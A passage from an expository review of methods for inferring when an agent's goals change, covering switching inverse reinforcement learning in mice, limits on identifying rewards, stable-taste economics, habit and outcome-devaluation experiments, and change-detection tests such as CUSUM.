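But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. Dynamic IRL applies one schedule to every trajectory, so if each mouse turns for home abruptly but at a different time, the method can recover only a gradual average. This could also explain why allowing dynamic IRL's weights to change much faster made little difference in the grid. The switching model also has more ways to fit the same behavior, because it can assign rewards to actions as well as places.

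Other researchers still prefer models of gradual change for some kinds of behavior. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue that dividing movement into separate states creates boundaries that don't exist in nature. They describe a freely moving animal's behavior using a set of shared features, or motifs, whose weights vary smoothly, so a mouse can be partly grooming and partly turning. Three of the four authors also worked on a switching model.

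That model is SWIRL, short for "switching IRL", which Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. SWIRL also lets it depend on where the animal is:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t).$$

A mouse at the water port has probably just drunk, so it is more likely to want something else next. SWIRL also lets the reward for an action depend on the last L places the animal visited, not just where it is now. Ke and colleagues report that this history dependence improved the model's performance on two animal datasets.

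Longer histories soon become impractical, because two visits in a labyrinth with 127 places already make 16,129 combinations. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, therefore use a recurrent neural network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a running summary of it. From this summary, the network f assigns a weight to each goal. The observer then combines the weight with how well each goal explains the action:

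$$P(z_t = k \mid \text{trajectory}) = \frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_{r_k}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_{r_j}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

They tested the model, called PRISM, on an agent that became frustrated. Each barrier it hit raised its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, so its chance of switching goals depended on how many barriers it had hit and not just on its current goal. On the same kind of error measure as before, PRISM scored 2.40 for the destination goal, which the agent started with, and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' model. A model with a single fixed reward had the lowest error for the destination goal, at 2.06, but the highest for giving up, at 6.74.

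### The fewest possible changes

Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence of rewards that explains the agent's policies with the fewest changes. They make no assumption about how often goals switch or what triggers the switches.

Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch over which one fixed reward could have produced every policy, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search from there. Making each stretch as long as possible never leads to extra switches, because a fixed reward that fits a long stretch also fits every part of it. The researchers prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of switches and that its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

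The smallest possible number of switches may be lower than the true number. If the agent's goal changed but its behavior stayed consistent with a single reward, the algorithm won't detect a switch.

The method also needs to know the policies very precisely. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid whose reward changed five times in 50 steps, and repeated this with ten different sets of rewards. Given the exact policies, the algorithm found all five switches every time. When it had to estimate the policies from observed trajectories, it found far fewer:

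| Trajectories observed | Switches found, on average |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The observer needs so much data because it estimates a separate policy for every cell at every step. If 200,000 trajectories were spread evenly over the 25 cells, each estimate would rest on 8,000 actions. By Shehab and colleagues' formula, the margin of error in the logarithm of a 20% probability would then be about 0.14. The smallest of the simulated changes altered each reward by at most 0.1, so a fixed reward could still fit within the margin. Like dynamic IRL, the method requires the agent to repeat the same sequence of goals on the same schedule, so it couldn't be used to analyze a goal that changed only once in an agent's life.

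Their other approach assumes that all the rewards are combinations of a few shared features, as in dynamic IRL, but the observer doesn't know the features and doesn't require the weights to vary smoothly. If the rewards at successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's *rank*. The observer therefore looks for the matrix of lowest rank that is consistent with the agent's policies:

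$$\min_{r,\nu}\ \operatorname{rank}\,[\,r_0\ \ r_1\ \cdots\ r_{T-1}\,].$$

Minimizing the rank directly is too hard, so the method minimizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. In a simulation with one feature for home and one for water, the method recovered cleaner features than dynamic IRL did. But dynamic IRL was too slow to process all the trajectories, so it used far fewer.

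### Following a reward as it changes

These methods analyze complete recordings. To infer an agent's reward while the agent is still acting, an observer needs an estimate it can keep updating. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) proposes a way to compute such an estimate for learners that follow noisy gradients of their reward.

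The observer sees these gradients but can't choose where the learners evaluate them, which is why the method is called passive. The observer keeps its own point in parameter space. When a learner's parameters are close to that point, the observer moves the point in the direction of the learner's gradient and adds random noise. In the long run, the point visits each region with a frequency proportional to the exponential of the reward there, so the logarithm of these frequencies gives the reward up to a constant.

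Many estimation methods shrink their step size over time so that the estimate settles. If the reward then jumps, the steps are too small to follow it. Krishnamurthy and Yin keep the step size constant, so the estimate stays noisy but can still follow changes in the reward.

To analyze how well this works, they assume that the reward jumps between a finite number of possibilities according to a slow Markov chain. They show that if the jumps occur on the same time scale as the observer's updates, then in the limit of small steps the observer's point behaves like a randomly moving particle whose average direction switches whenever the reward does. The point therefore responds to the new reward even if the observer isn't told about the jump. But the result describes a limit, so an observer with a particular step size can't use it to work out how wrong its estimate is at a given moment.

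### What better prediction shows

Nobody can observe a mouse's true reward, so researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict held-out behavior. Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and tested on a fifth of them at a time. With three goals, PRISM scored −0.65 on average, against −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single fixed reward. If these scores are natural logarithms, the models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively. Guessing at random among the four possible moves would give 25%.

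However, PRISM's score may not measure true forecasting, because the network that weights the goals receives the action the model has to predict as part of its input. Suppose one goal gives action A a 73% probability, another gives action B a 73% probability, and the agent chooses by tossing a coin. A model that weights the goals without access to the choice can do no better than 50% on average. A network that receives the choice as input can put all its weight on the matching goal and score 73% every time. If Sheng and colleagues used the same weights to calculate the held-out scores, some of the improvement could have come from including the current action in the input.

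Even an honest forecast is more direct evidence of a changing policy than of a changing reward. If rewards may depend on actions as well as places, some reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A model that switches among rewards can therefore predict no better than one that switches among arbitrary policies with no goals behind them. Inferring a reward becomes useful when it predicts what the agent will do in new circumstances.

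Shehab and colleagues tested this in simulation. They recovered changing rewards on an open grid, worked out the best policies for those rewards on a grid with barriers, and scored how well these policies predicted an agent with the true reward. A higher score is better:

| Source of the policy | Score on the grid with barriers |
|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 |
| Reward with few shared features | −1.252 |
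| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 |
| Fixed reward | −1.324 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 |

Dynamic IRL predicted the agent's behavior less well here than the fixed reward did, but better on another new grid, where the agent tended to get stuck in some cells. A changing reward that fits past behavior well can therefore still predict the agent's next actions poorly. An equivalent test with mice might involve blocking a corridor or moving the water.

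The mice's goals in the labyrinth may have changed less than the inferred rewards did. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling reward for water to satiation and fatigue, but a mouse is unlikely to tire in six seconds. Sheng and colleagues mention that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that had learned that the port would be empty for a while after a drink would have had a reason to leave even if it was still thirsty.

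The two groups of mice provide some independent evidence, since the experimenters had made one of them thirsty. The water map appeared only in that group, as expected. However, the other group had no water port, so the map could be missing there either because those mice didn't want water or because there was none to find.

Brain measurements offer another check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behavior, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared them with measured levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. This relationship is too weak to confirm any one inferred goal, and dopamine also doesn't directly measure what an animal wants.

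### How many goals does a mouse have?

The number of goals is partly the modeler's choice. In Ashwood and colleagues' simulation, models with two and three maps predicted held-out behavior equally well, and the researchers reported the two-map model because they knew two was the true number. For the thirsty mice, predictive performance began to level off at two maps, and a third map repeated the water map. For these mice, Zhu and colleagues also settled on two goals, which they called "thirsty" and "tired". They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters. Both Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues reported three goals for mice from the same experiment, with exploration as the third.

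These analyses didn't all use the same trajectories. Ashwood and colleagues' clustering algorithm selected similar ones, which may have excluded much of the thirsty mice's exploration. But even with a single set of trajectories, held-out prediction doesn't always favor one number. Sheng and colleagues give PRISM's scores for the labyrinth and for recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely:

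| Number of goals | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The scores are still rising at six goals in both cases. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice because the labyrinth has two obvious destinations, the gains shrink after three, and SWIRL's main results also use three. They chose four for the robot arms because any more would have split the recordings into pieces too short to interpret. If the network does use the current action to choose the goal, its scores would tend to keep rising, since each new goal gives it another policy to match to the action.

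Zhu and colleagues see choosing the number of goals as an advantage because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide an animal's behavior. Some Bayesian methods instead infer the number from the data, but Zhu and colleagues say that the simpler methods often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them. A later version avoids this by assuming that goals persist, so the inferred number again depends partly on what the researchers assumed about switching.

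Zhu and colleagues' other mouse experiment raises the question of whether all these states are goals. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The data covered 64 sessions, and the model based each choice on the previous three choices and their results. Models with several goals predicted held-out choices much better than models with one. The BIC supported either two or three, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically:

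| Inferred goal | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stayed after getting water and switched after getting none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stayed after getting water and chose at random after getting none | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switched, whatever had happened | 56% |

The mice probably wanted water under all three. "Exploration" occurred mainly just after the water had moved, when a mouse had reason to doubt what it had learned about the spouts. The model can only represent a change in behavior as a change in reward, but here the mouse's strategy or beliefs may have changed instead.

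Whether a goal has changed also depends on what the observer counts as part of the situation. If the situation is only the mouse's location, its reward changes when it has drunk enough. If the situation also includes its thirst and tiredness, one fixed reward can account for the whole trip, with water valuable when the mouse is thirsty and rest valuable when it is tired. The two descriptions can predict the same behavior, although the mouse's goal changes only in the first.

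## Can a changed goal be told apart from changed knowledge or skill?

In the apples and pears example, the agent's choices reversed although its goal had not changed. An observer can tell a changed goal from changed knowledge, skill or circumstances only by intervening or by making assumptions about how the agent turns its goal into behavior.

### One record, three explanations

A commuter takes route A to work fifty times and then takes route B fifty times. Route B has a view of the sea. Suppose that her choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that each minute of travel costs her one point. At least three explanations fit:

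- She only wants to get to work quickly. She thought that A took 20 minutes and B took 25, until a colleague told her that B takes 15.
- She always knew that A takes 20 minutes and B takes 25. She used not to care about the view, but now it is worth 10 points to her.
- She only wants to get to work quickly and has always known the travel times, but roadworks have slowed A from 20 minutes to 30, while B still takes 25.

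In each case, A is worth 5 points more to her than B for the first fifty trips, and B is worth 5 points more than A afterwards. She takes the better route 99.3% of the time, so this exact record has a 51% probability under every explanation. It therefore doesn't change the observer's odds between the explanations. An observer using one of the switching-reward models would infer a change of goal just as readily if her beliefs had changed as if she had come to like the view.

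The observer could time both routes to find out whether there had been roadworks. But that wouldn't reveal what the commuter believed, since her colleague could have been wrong. It would help more to know how she could have learned about B, because her fifty trips on A gave her no information about it. If she had no map and no colleague to ask, the learning explanation becomes less likely.

A new skill can have the same effect as new knowledge. If she cycles and route B has a steep hill, it might take her 25 minutes when she is unfit and 15 once she has trained.

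The original three explanations do predict different responses to some interventions:

| Intervention | She learned that B is faster | She came to like the view | Roadworks slowed A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her the true times before her first trip | Takes B from the start | Starts with A | Starts with A |
| Hide the view after she has switched | Stays with B | Goes back to A | Stays with B |
| Make sure A takes 20 minutes after she has switched | Stays with B | Stays with B | Goes back to A |

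Other interventions, such as slowing B by ten minutes, would not distinguish the three cases. She would go back to A in all three, because she dislikes delay in each. An observer who arrives after the switch cannot give her the information early, and would need a second commuter who resembles the first one as she was at the start.

### Any goal fits any behavior

So far we have assumed that the commuter usually picks the route she thinks is better. Without that assumption the ambiguity is far worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by its reward function and its *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy.

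Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. Seeing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Cao and colleagues could identify a reward from two sufficiently different environments only because they assumed they knew how the agent planned.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then consider three absurd explanations of an agent's behavior:

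- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this behavior.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits. Running that planner on that reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant, provided the programming language can express these steps briefly.

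A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe the agent's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their behavior would have to specify how strong the effect was for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about program length as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

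They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p by

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R).$$

An agent with planner −p and reward −R behaves exactly like one with planner p and reward R, and its description is only a few symbols longer. Someone trying to help the agent could therefore end up working against it.

The argument also applies to goals that change. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann allow the agent's situation to include its whole history. An agent that takes A on the first fifty trips and B on the next fifty is then following a single policy, and any reward function fits that policy, whether or not the function depends on the date.

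The equation above also describes two ways an agent could change. On the right side, the agent plans as before but its goal has reversed. On the left side, it has kept its goal but now plans as if it wanted the opposite. Each differs from the original agent by one minus sign and the date of the change. The two agents behave identically in every environment, so their behavior can't rule out the second explanation. Most people would dismiss it because of what they assume about agents.

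### Assumptions about how agents plan

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An observer can use such assumptions too, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider only a few kinds of planner. An agent may have false beliefs, choose somewhat at random, or discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. The observer infers these features and the agent's preferences together.

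Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's choice while its goal and knowledge stay the same. An agent that divides each reward by one plus the delay in days prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 to it now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. On day 30, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 is worth only $55, so the agent takes the $100.

In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store she passes on the way. An observer who assumes that she plans consistently might conclude that her goal changed. Under their model, she may instead have preferred the café all along but failed to predict how tempting the donuts would be up close. The model also allows that she may have wanted donuts from the start and not known that a nearer store was open.

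They tested the model against human judgment. In three episodes, an agent chose the donut store twice and the café once, when it took a long detour to avoid passing the donuts. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of the 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café (margin of error 7 points). That agrees with the model but is also consistent with an even split. The paths were invented, so neither answer could be checked against a true preference.

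Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks with known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, whose method learns a planner from examples and also assumes that the planner is close to noisily rational. An observer could pay the commuter for every minute she saves on some unfamiliar journeys, see how well she picks routes, and use the result to interpret her unpaid trips.

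The observer would have to run such tests before and after the switch to find out whether her goal had changed. If she planned equally well each time, better planning would be a less likely explanation for the switch. The observer would still be assuming that she plans the same way whether or not anyone is paying her.

### The case for stable tastes

Some economists prefer not to explain behavior by a change of goal. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as constant over time and much the same for everyone, and explaining changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes.

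They can do this because they define tastes in terms of what people get out of goods rather than the goods themselves. Someone who listens to music wants *appreciation*, which takes both time and skill. Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 1 point, and an hour of television is worth 1.5. A novice gets one unit from an hour of music and would enjoy television more. A trained listener gets two units and prefers music. Training has doubled the value of an hour of music without changing the value of a unit of appreciation. Stigler and Becker call the listener's accumulated skill *consumption capital*. A novice who looks ahead may listen partly to build it up.

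Heroin addiction works the other way in their account. Each dose reduces the euphoria a user can get from later doses. If users are unwilling to give up much euphoria, they take more and more heroin while getting less and less out of it. An observer who counted doses might think the users' desire was growing.

Stigler and Becker explain several other apparent changes of taste similarly. Young people adapt faster than old people to a permanent change in their environment because they have more years to benefit from new skills, even if both want the same things. Advertising changes what consumers believe a product will do for them, correctly or not, rather than what they want.

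Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They complain that changing tastes can explain anything. But an observer can't see consumption capital either, and could attribute almost any increase in listening to music to enough hidden skill. Their account makes some testable predictions. For example, a higher price should reduce use much more for goods that become more rewarding with practice than for harmful addictive goods. But this prediction only distinguishes between two kinds of addiction that both involve stable tastes, so confirming it wouldn't show that tastes are stable.

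### How much must tastes have changed?

Purchases can sometimes show that no fixed preferences fit a person's choices. Suppose tobacco costs £1 a pack and food £2 a basket, and someone buys 2 packs and 4 baskets. A year later tobacco costs £2 and food £1, and she buys 4 packs and 2 baskets. She spends £10 each time, but in each year the other year's purchases would have cost only £8. She chose each bundle when she could have had the other one and £2 left over, so if she prefers more to less, no fixed preferences can explain both choices.

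Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, add a changing taste for one good to such tests. The consumer's utility in period t is

$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \alpha_t q_1,$$

where q lists the quantities she buys, q₁ is the amount of tobacco, v is a fixed utility function, and α_t raises or lowers the value of each unit of tobacco. If an extra pound is worth λ_t to her, she behaves as if her tastes were fixed and the price of tobacco were

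$$\tilde p_t = p_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{\lambda_t}.$$

The purchases in the example make sense if a pack has become worth a little over £1 more to her. Her effective price in the second year is then just under £1, and at that price the first year's purchases would cost more than the second year's.

Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount of tobacco bought is different in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone, represented by α_t, can fit any purchases at any prices. As with a reward that can change at every step, no such data can refute the model. They therefore look for the smallest taste changes that fit the purchases, measured by the sum of the squared values of α_t, though actual tastes may have changed more.

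Adams and colleagues applied the method to British household spending surveys from 1980 to 2000. They studied people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, split them by education, and compared light, moderate and heavy smokers in each group. Each survey covered different households, so the researchers had to assume that changing tastes would not alter people's ranking by tobacco spending.

Tobacco became considerably more expensive relative to other goods, but the price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, more educated people had turned away from tobacco significantly more than less educated people, but among heavy smokers the difference was not significant.

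These people's goals may not have changed. Adams and colleagues report that surveys found 25.8% of people believed smoking caused heart disease in 1984, compared with 80.6% in 1996. A smoker who had always valued her health, and stopped when she learned of the danger, would appear in their results as someone whose taste for tobacco had fallen. Adams and colleagues suggest that new information may have caused the change, but leave a formal test to later work.

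Price changes, too, can coincide with other changes that affect what people buy. Rees-Jones and Rozema found in *Price Isn't Everything* that when American states raised cigarette taxes, funding for antismoking programs, media coverage of smoking and restrictions on where people could smoke also increased. Smokers' reactions to these other changes could be mistaken for reactions to the price.

### Medical decisions as changing beliefs

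The liver-transplant study by Hüyük and colleagues used American records of patients who registered between 1995 and 2020. Whenever an organ became available, someone had to choose a patient from the waiting list. The model represents the benefit of each match as a weighted sum of eight features, including the patient's age, whether the patient was on life support, and how well the blood types matched. It treats the decision-maker as a learner who doesn't know the true weights ρ, which are fixed, and acts on beliefs about them that change over time.

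In one version of the method, the decision-maker learns by Bayes' rule from the outcome of each match, which the observer never sees. The decision-maker's uncertainty about the weights, Σ_t, follows

$$\Sigma_{t+1}^{-1} = \Sigma_t^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,x_t x_t^{\top},$$

where x_t lists the features of the chosen match and σ² is the amount of random variation in outcomes. Each match adds information, so the uncertainty can only shrink. If there were just one feature with the same value every time, and the decision-maker began with almost no information, the 50th outcome would move the estimate by about a fiftieth of the difference between that outcome and the expected one. A large, sudden change after years of experience would therefore be hard to explain as learning of this kind.

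The other version assumes only that the beliefs drift by small random steps, which makes it more flexible but loses this advantage. Ashwood and colleagues' model of mice makes the same assumption about the weights of the animals' goals. The two models explain nearly the same pattern, one as a change in beliefs and the other as a change in goals, and the choices alone don't favor either explanation.

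Hüyük and colleagues also built seven simulated decision-makers to test the method's accuracy. One knew the true weights throughout. The others learned them in different ways, and one of these later forgot part of what it had learned. None of them changed its goal, so the simulations could not show whether the method would mistake a new goal for new knowledge.

One suggested use of the method is to check whether a new medical guideline has changed what doctors consider important. But a doctor may follow a guideline because the rules require it, without changing her beliefs or goals. An observer would need other evidence, such as her decisions in cases the guideline doesn't cover.

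### When an outcome loses its value but the behavior continues

An agent can also keep behaving the same way after it has stopped wanting the result. Psychologists study this in animals with *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less desirable by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with something that makes the rat ill. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again. They give it no food during this test, so that it can't learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant result and has to work out from what it already knows that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

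*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarizes a long series of these experiments. After moderate training, animals press the lever less once the food has lost its value, but after much longer training they keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behavior *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions the animal performs more automatically, without the goal in mind. An observer who inferred an overtrained rat's goal from its lever presses would conclude that it still wanted the food.

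*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* shows how researchers control for other explanations. Each mouse had learned to press a lever for one flavor of liquid food. Before one test it had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavor, and before another it filled up on a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for. Fullness alone could not explain this difference, because the mice drank similar amounts both times.

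A change in an animal's preferences may show in some of its behavior but not in the rest. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice that had trained for a long time kept pressing the lever after their reward had lost its value, but how much they licked and how often they checked for the reward still depended on its value. An observer who recorded only the lever presses would have missed the change in preference.

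The amount of training does not reliably indicate whether behavior is a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats trained for 16 sessions, but not in rats trained for 31. It also did not reduce pressing in rats trained for only two or eight sessions, which had hardly had time to form a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats' lever pressing quickly became insensitive to devaluation when the appearance of the lever signaled the start of each trial.

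Continuing to work for an outcome is evidence of habit only if the outcome has lost its value to the person. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when devaluation is too weak, researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who still wants the reward has good reason to keep working for it. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of how much the person wants the outcome, such as whether they still eat a food reward when they can have it without working for it.

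## How soon can a change of goal be detected, and how fast does old evidence lose value?

A habit can hide a change of goal for as long as the habit lasts. Once the new goal shows in the agent's choices, how soon an observer notices depends on how much those choices differ from the earlier ones and how many false alarms the observer will tolerate. The calculations here assume that the agent's skill, beliefs and circumstances stay the same, so that a change in its choices means a change of goal.

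### The cumulative-sum test

The problem comes from factory inspection, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) recount in *Quickest Change Detection*. Early inspectors plotted measurements on a chart and stopped the machine when one fell outside set limits. They judged each measurement by itself, so small faults could go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements instead, which became the *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) test.

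Suppose an observer knows that the two-option agent prefers A, and wants to notice when it starts to prefer B. The observer keeps a running total, starting at zero, and does the following after every choice:

1. Add 1 if the agent chose B and subtract 1 if it chose A.
2. If the total is now below zero, set it back to zero.
3. If the total has reached a chosen threshold, raise the alarm.

The 1 is the evidence in each choice, in nats. For other agents, the observer adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the action:

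$$S_n = \max\Bigl(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a_n)}{P_{\text{old}}(a_n)}\Bigr)$$

While the agent still prefers A, each choice lowers the total by 0.46 on average, so the total stays near zero. After the reversal, each choice raises it by 0.46 on average. The second step makes the test fast because it keeps the length of the earlier record from affecting how soon the reversal is detected. Without that step, the observer would be as slow as the one who assumed a fixed goal.

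Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that a threshold of ln γ keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ observations or more, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains. For at most one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the threshold is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, and the average delay is about 9.2/0.46, or 20 choices. The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so a limit of one false alarm per million observations would raise it to only about 30 choices.

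Lorden's threshold is a little higher than necessary for this agent. The total moves in whole steps, so it has to reach 10 to raise an alarm, which happens by chance about once in 75,000 choices. A threshold of 8 would give a false alarm about once in 10,200 choices and cut the delay to 16 choices.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), no test has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so Lorden compared tests by their worst-case delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that he showed CUSUM is close to optimal by that standard when false alarms are very rare, and that George Moustakides later proved it is exactly optimal. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the standard pessimistic because it assumes that the choices before the change are the least helpful for detecting it. In this example, the total would be exactly zero when the preference reverses. The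 alarm comes sooner if the agent happened to pick B a few times just before the reversal.

An observer that doesn't know what the new goal would be can keep a separate total for each candidate goal and raise the threshold by the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the threshold rises by 4.6 nats, so detection takes about ten more choices if the new goal is as easy to recognize as a preference for B.

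### Goals that recommend nearly the same choices

The general approximation for the delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{old}})},$$

so it is inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) also notes. Suppose the agent's preference reverses as before, but the preferred option is worth less than 1 point more than the other. Weak preferences are hard to see in the first place, so the evidence shrinks with the square of the difference:

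| Difference in reward | Nats per choice | Delay by the formula | Delay with the lowest permissible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 20 choices | 16 choices |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 choices | 610 choices |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 choices | 5,700 choices |

With the threshold fixed at ln 10,000, the delay grows without limit as the old and new goals lead to increasingly similar choices. The last column shows the delay for an observer who lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping false alarms to one per 10,000 choices. The delay then stays below 10,000 choices even when the two goals produce almost identical behavior, but only because the alarm goes off after about 10,000 choices whether or not the goal has changed.

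A change between strongly conflicting goals is still slow to detect if they rarely call for different behavior. If the old and new goals differ as much as A and B do, but only in one situation out of every hundred, the observer gets 0.0046 nats per observation on average and needs about 2,000 observations. If the new reward differs from the old one only by shaping, the policy stays the same and the delay is infinite.

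### Alarms based on a prior

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability that the change will happen at any given step. Call it ρ. In a test devised by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, the observer updates the probability that the change has already happened after every choice, and raises the alarm once this probability reaches 1 − α. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the average delay for very small α as approximately

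$$\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{D(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) + |\ln(1-\rho)|}.$$

At realistic values of α, the formula underestimates the delay. In one simulation with a threshold of 99%, it predicts 9 observations, but the average was 13.9. The formula leaves out the evidence needed to overcome the observer's initial doubt that a change has just happened. For the two-option agent with ρ = 0.001, the initial odds against a change are about 1,000 to 1, and reaching 99% takes up to 26 choices on average, which is close to CUSUM's delay.

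The two terms in the denominator are evidence from behavior and evidence from the prior. If behavior provides much less evidence than the prior, the observer raises the alarm mainly because it expected a change by now. With ρ = 0.001 and α = 1%, an observer who learned nothing from the agent's choices would still raise the alarm after about 4,600 choices. In another of Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples, each observation carried 0.005 nats, as in the middle row of the table. The change was invisible on a plot, and Shiryaev's test took about 500 observations to detect it, even though the test required only 80% confidence.

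The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does not require the observer to know the new policy. The observer tracks the *run length*, the time since the last change, which either grows by one or drops to zero with each observation (*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals*, 2023). The observer keeps a probability for every possible run length and, for each one, estimates the current policy using only the data since the corresponding change. Computation therefore grows with the square of the number of observations.

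Detecting a change takes modestly more evidence when the observer doesn't know the new policy in advance. Suppose the agent picks A 73 times out of 100 and then picks B 15 times out of 20. An observer who considers any choice probability equally likely after a change would find the last 20 choices about 800 times as probable if a change came just before them as if there were no change. For an observer who knew both preferences in advance, the ratio would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000. On a log scale, the difference is 3.3 nats, or about seven choices' worth of evidence.

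### Finding a change in past purchases

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, make even fewer assumptions about the agent. Their method looks for a change of goal in a complete record of prices and purchases, so it can't serve as a live alarm. As in the tobacco study, there is a fixed utility function v, but tastes jump once instead of changing in every period. From an unknown time τ onward, each good gains a fixed utility bonus per unit, listed in α. For each possible τ, the observer checks whether some v and α make every purchase the best one affordable. The observer can do this by solving a set of linear inequalities, without guessing the form of v. If the data are noisy, there may be no τ that fits exactly, so the observer chooses the one for which the inequalities need the smallest correction.

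In simulations with two goods, Aprem and Krishnamurthy judged this method comparable to a CUSUM test that was given the utility functions from before and after the change.

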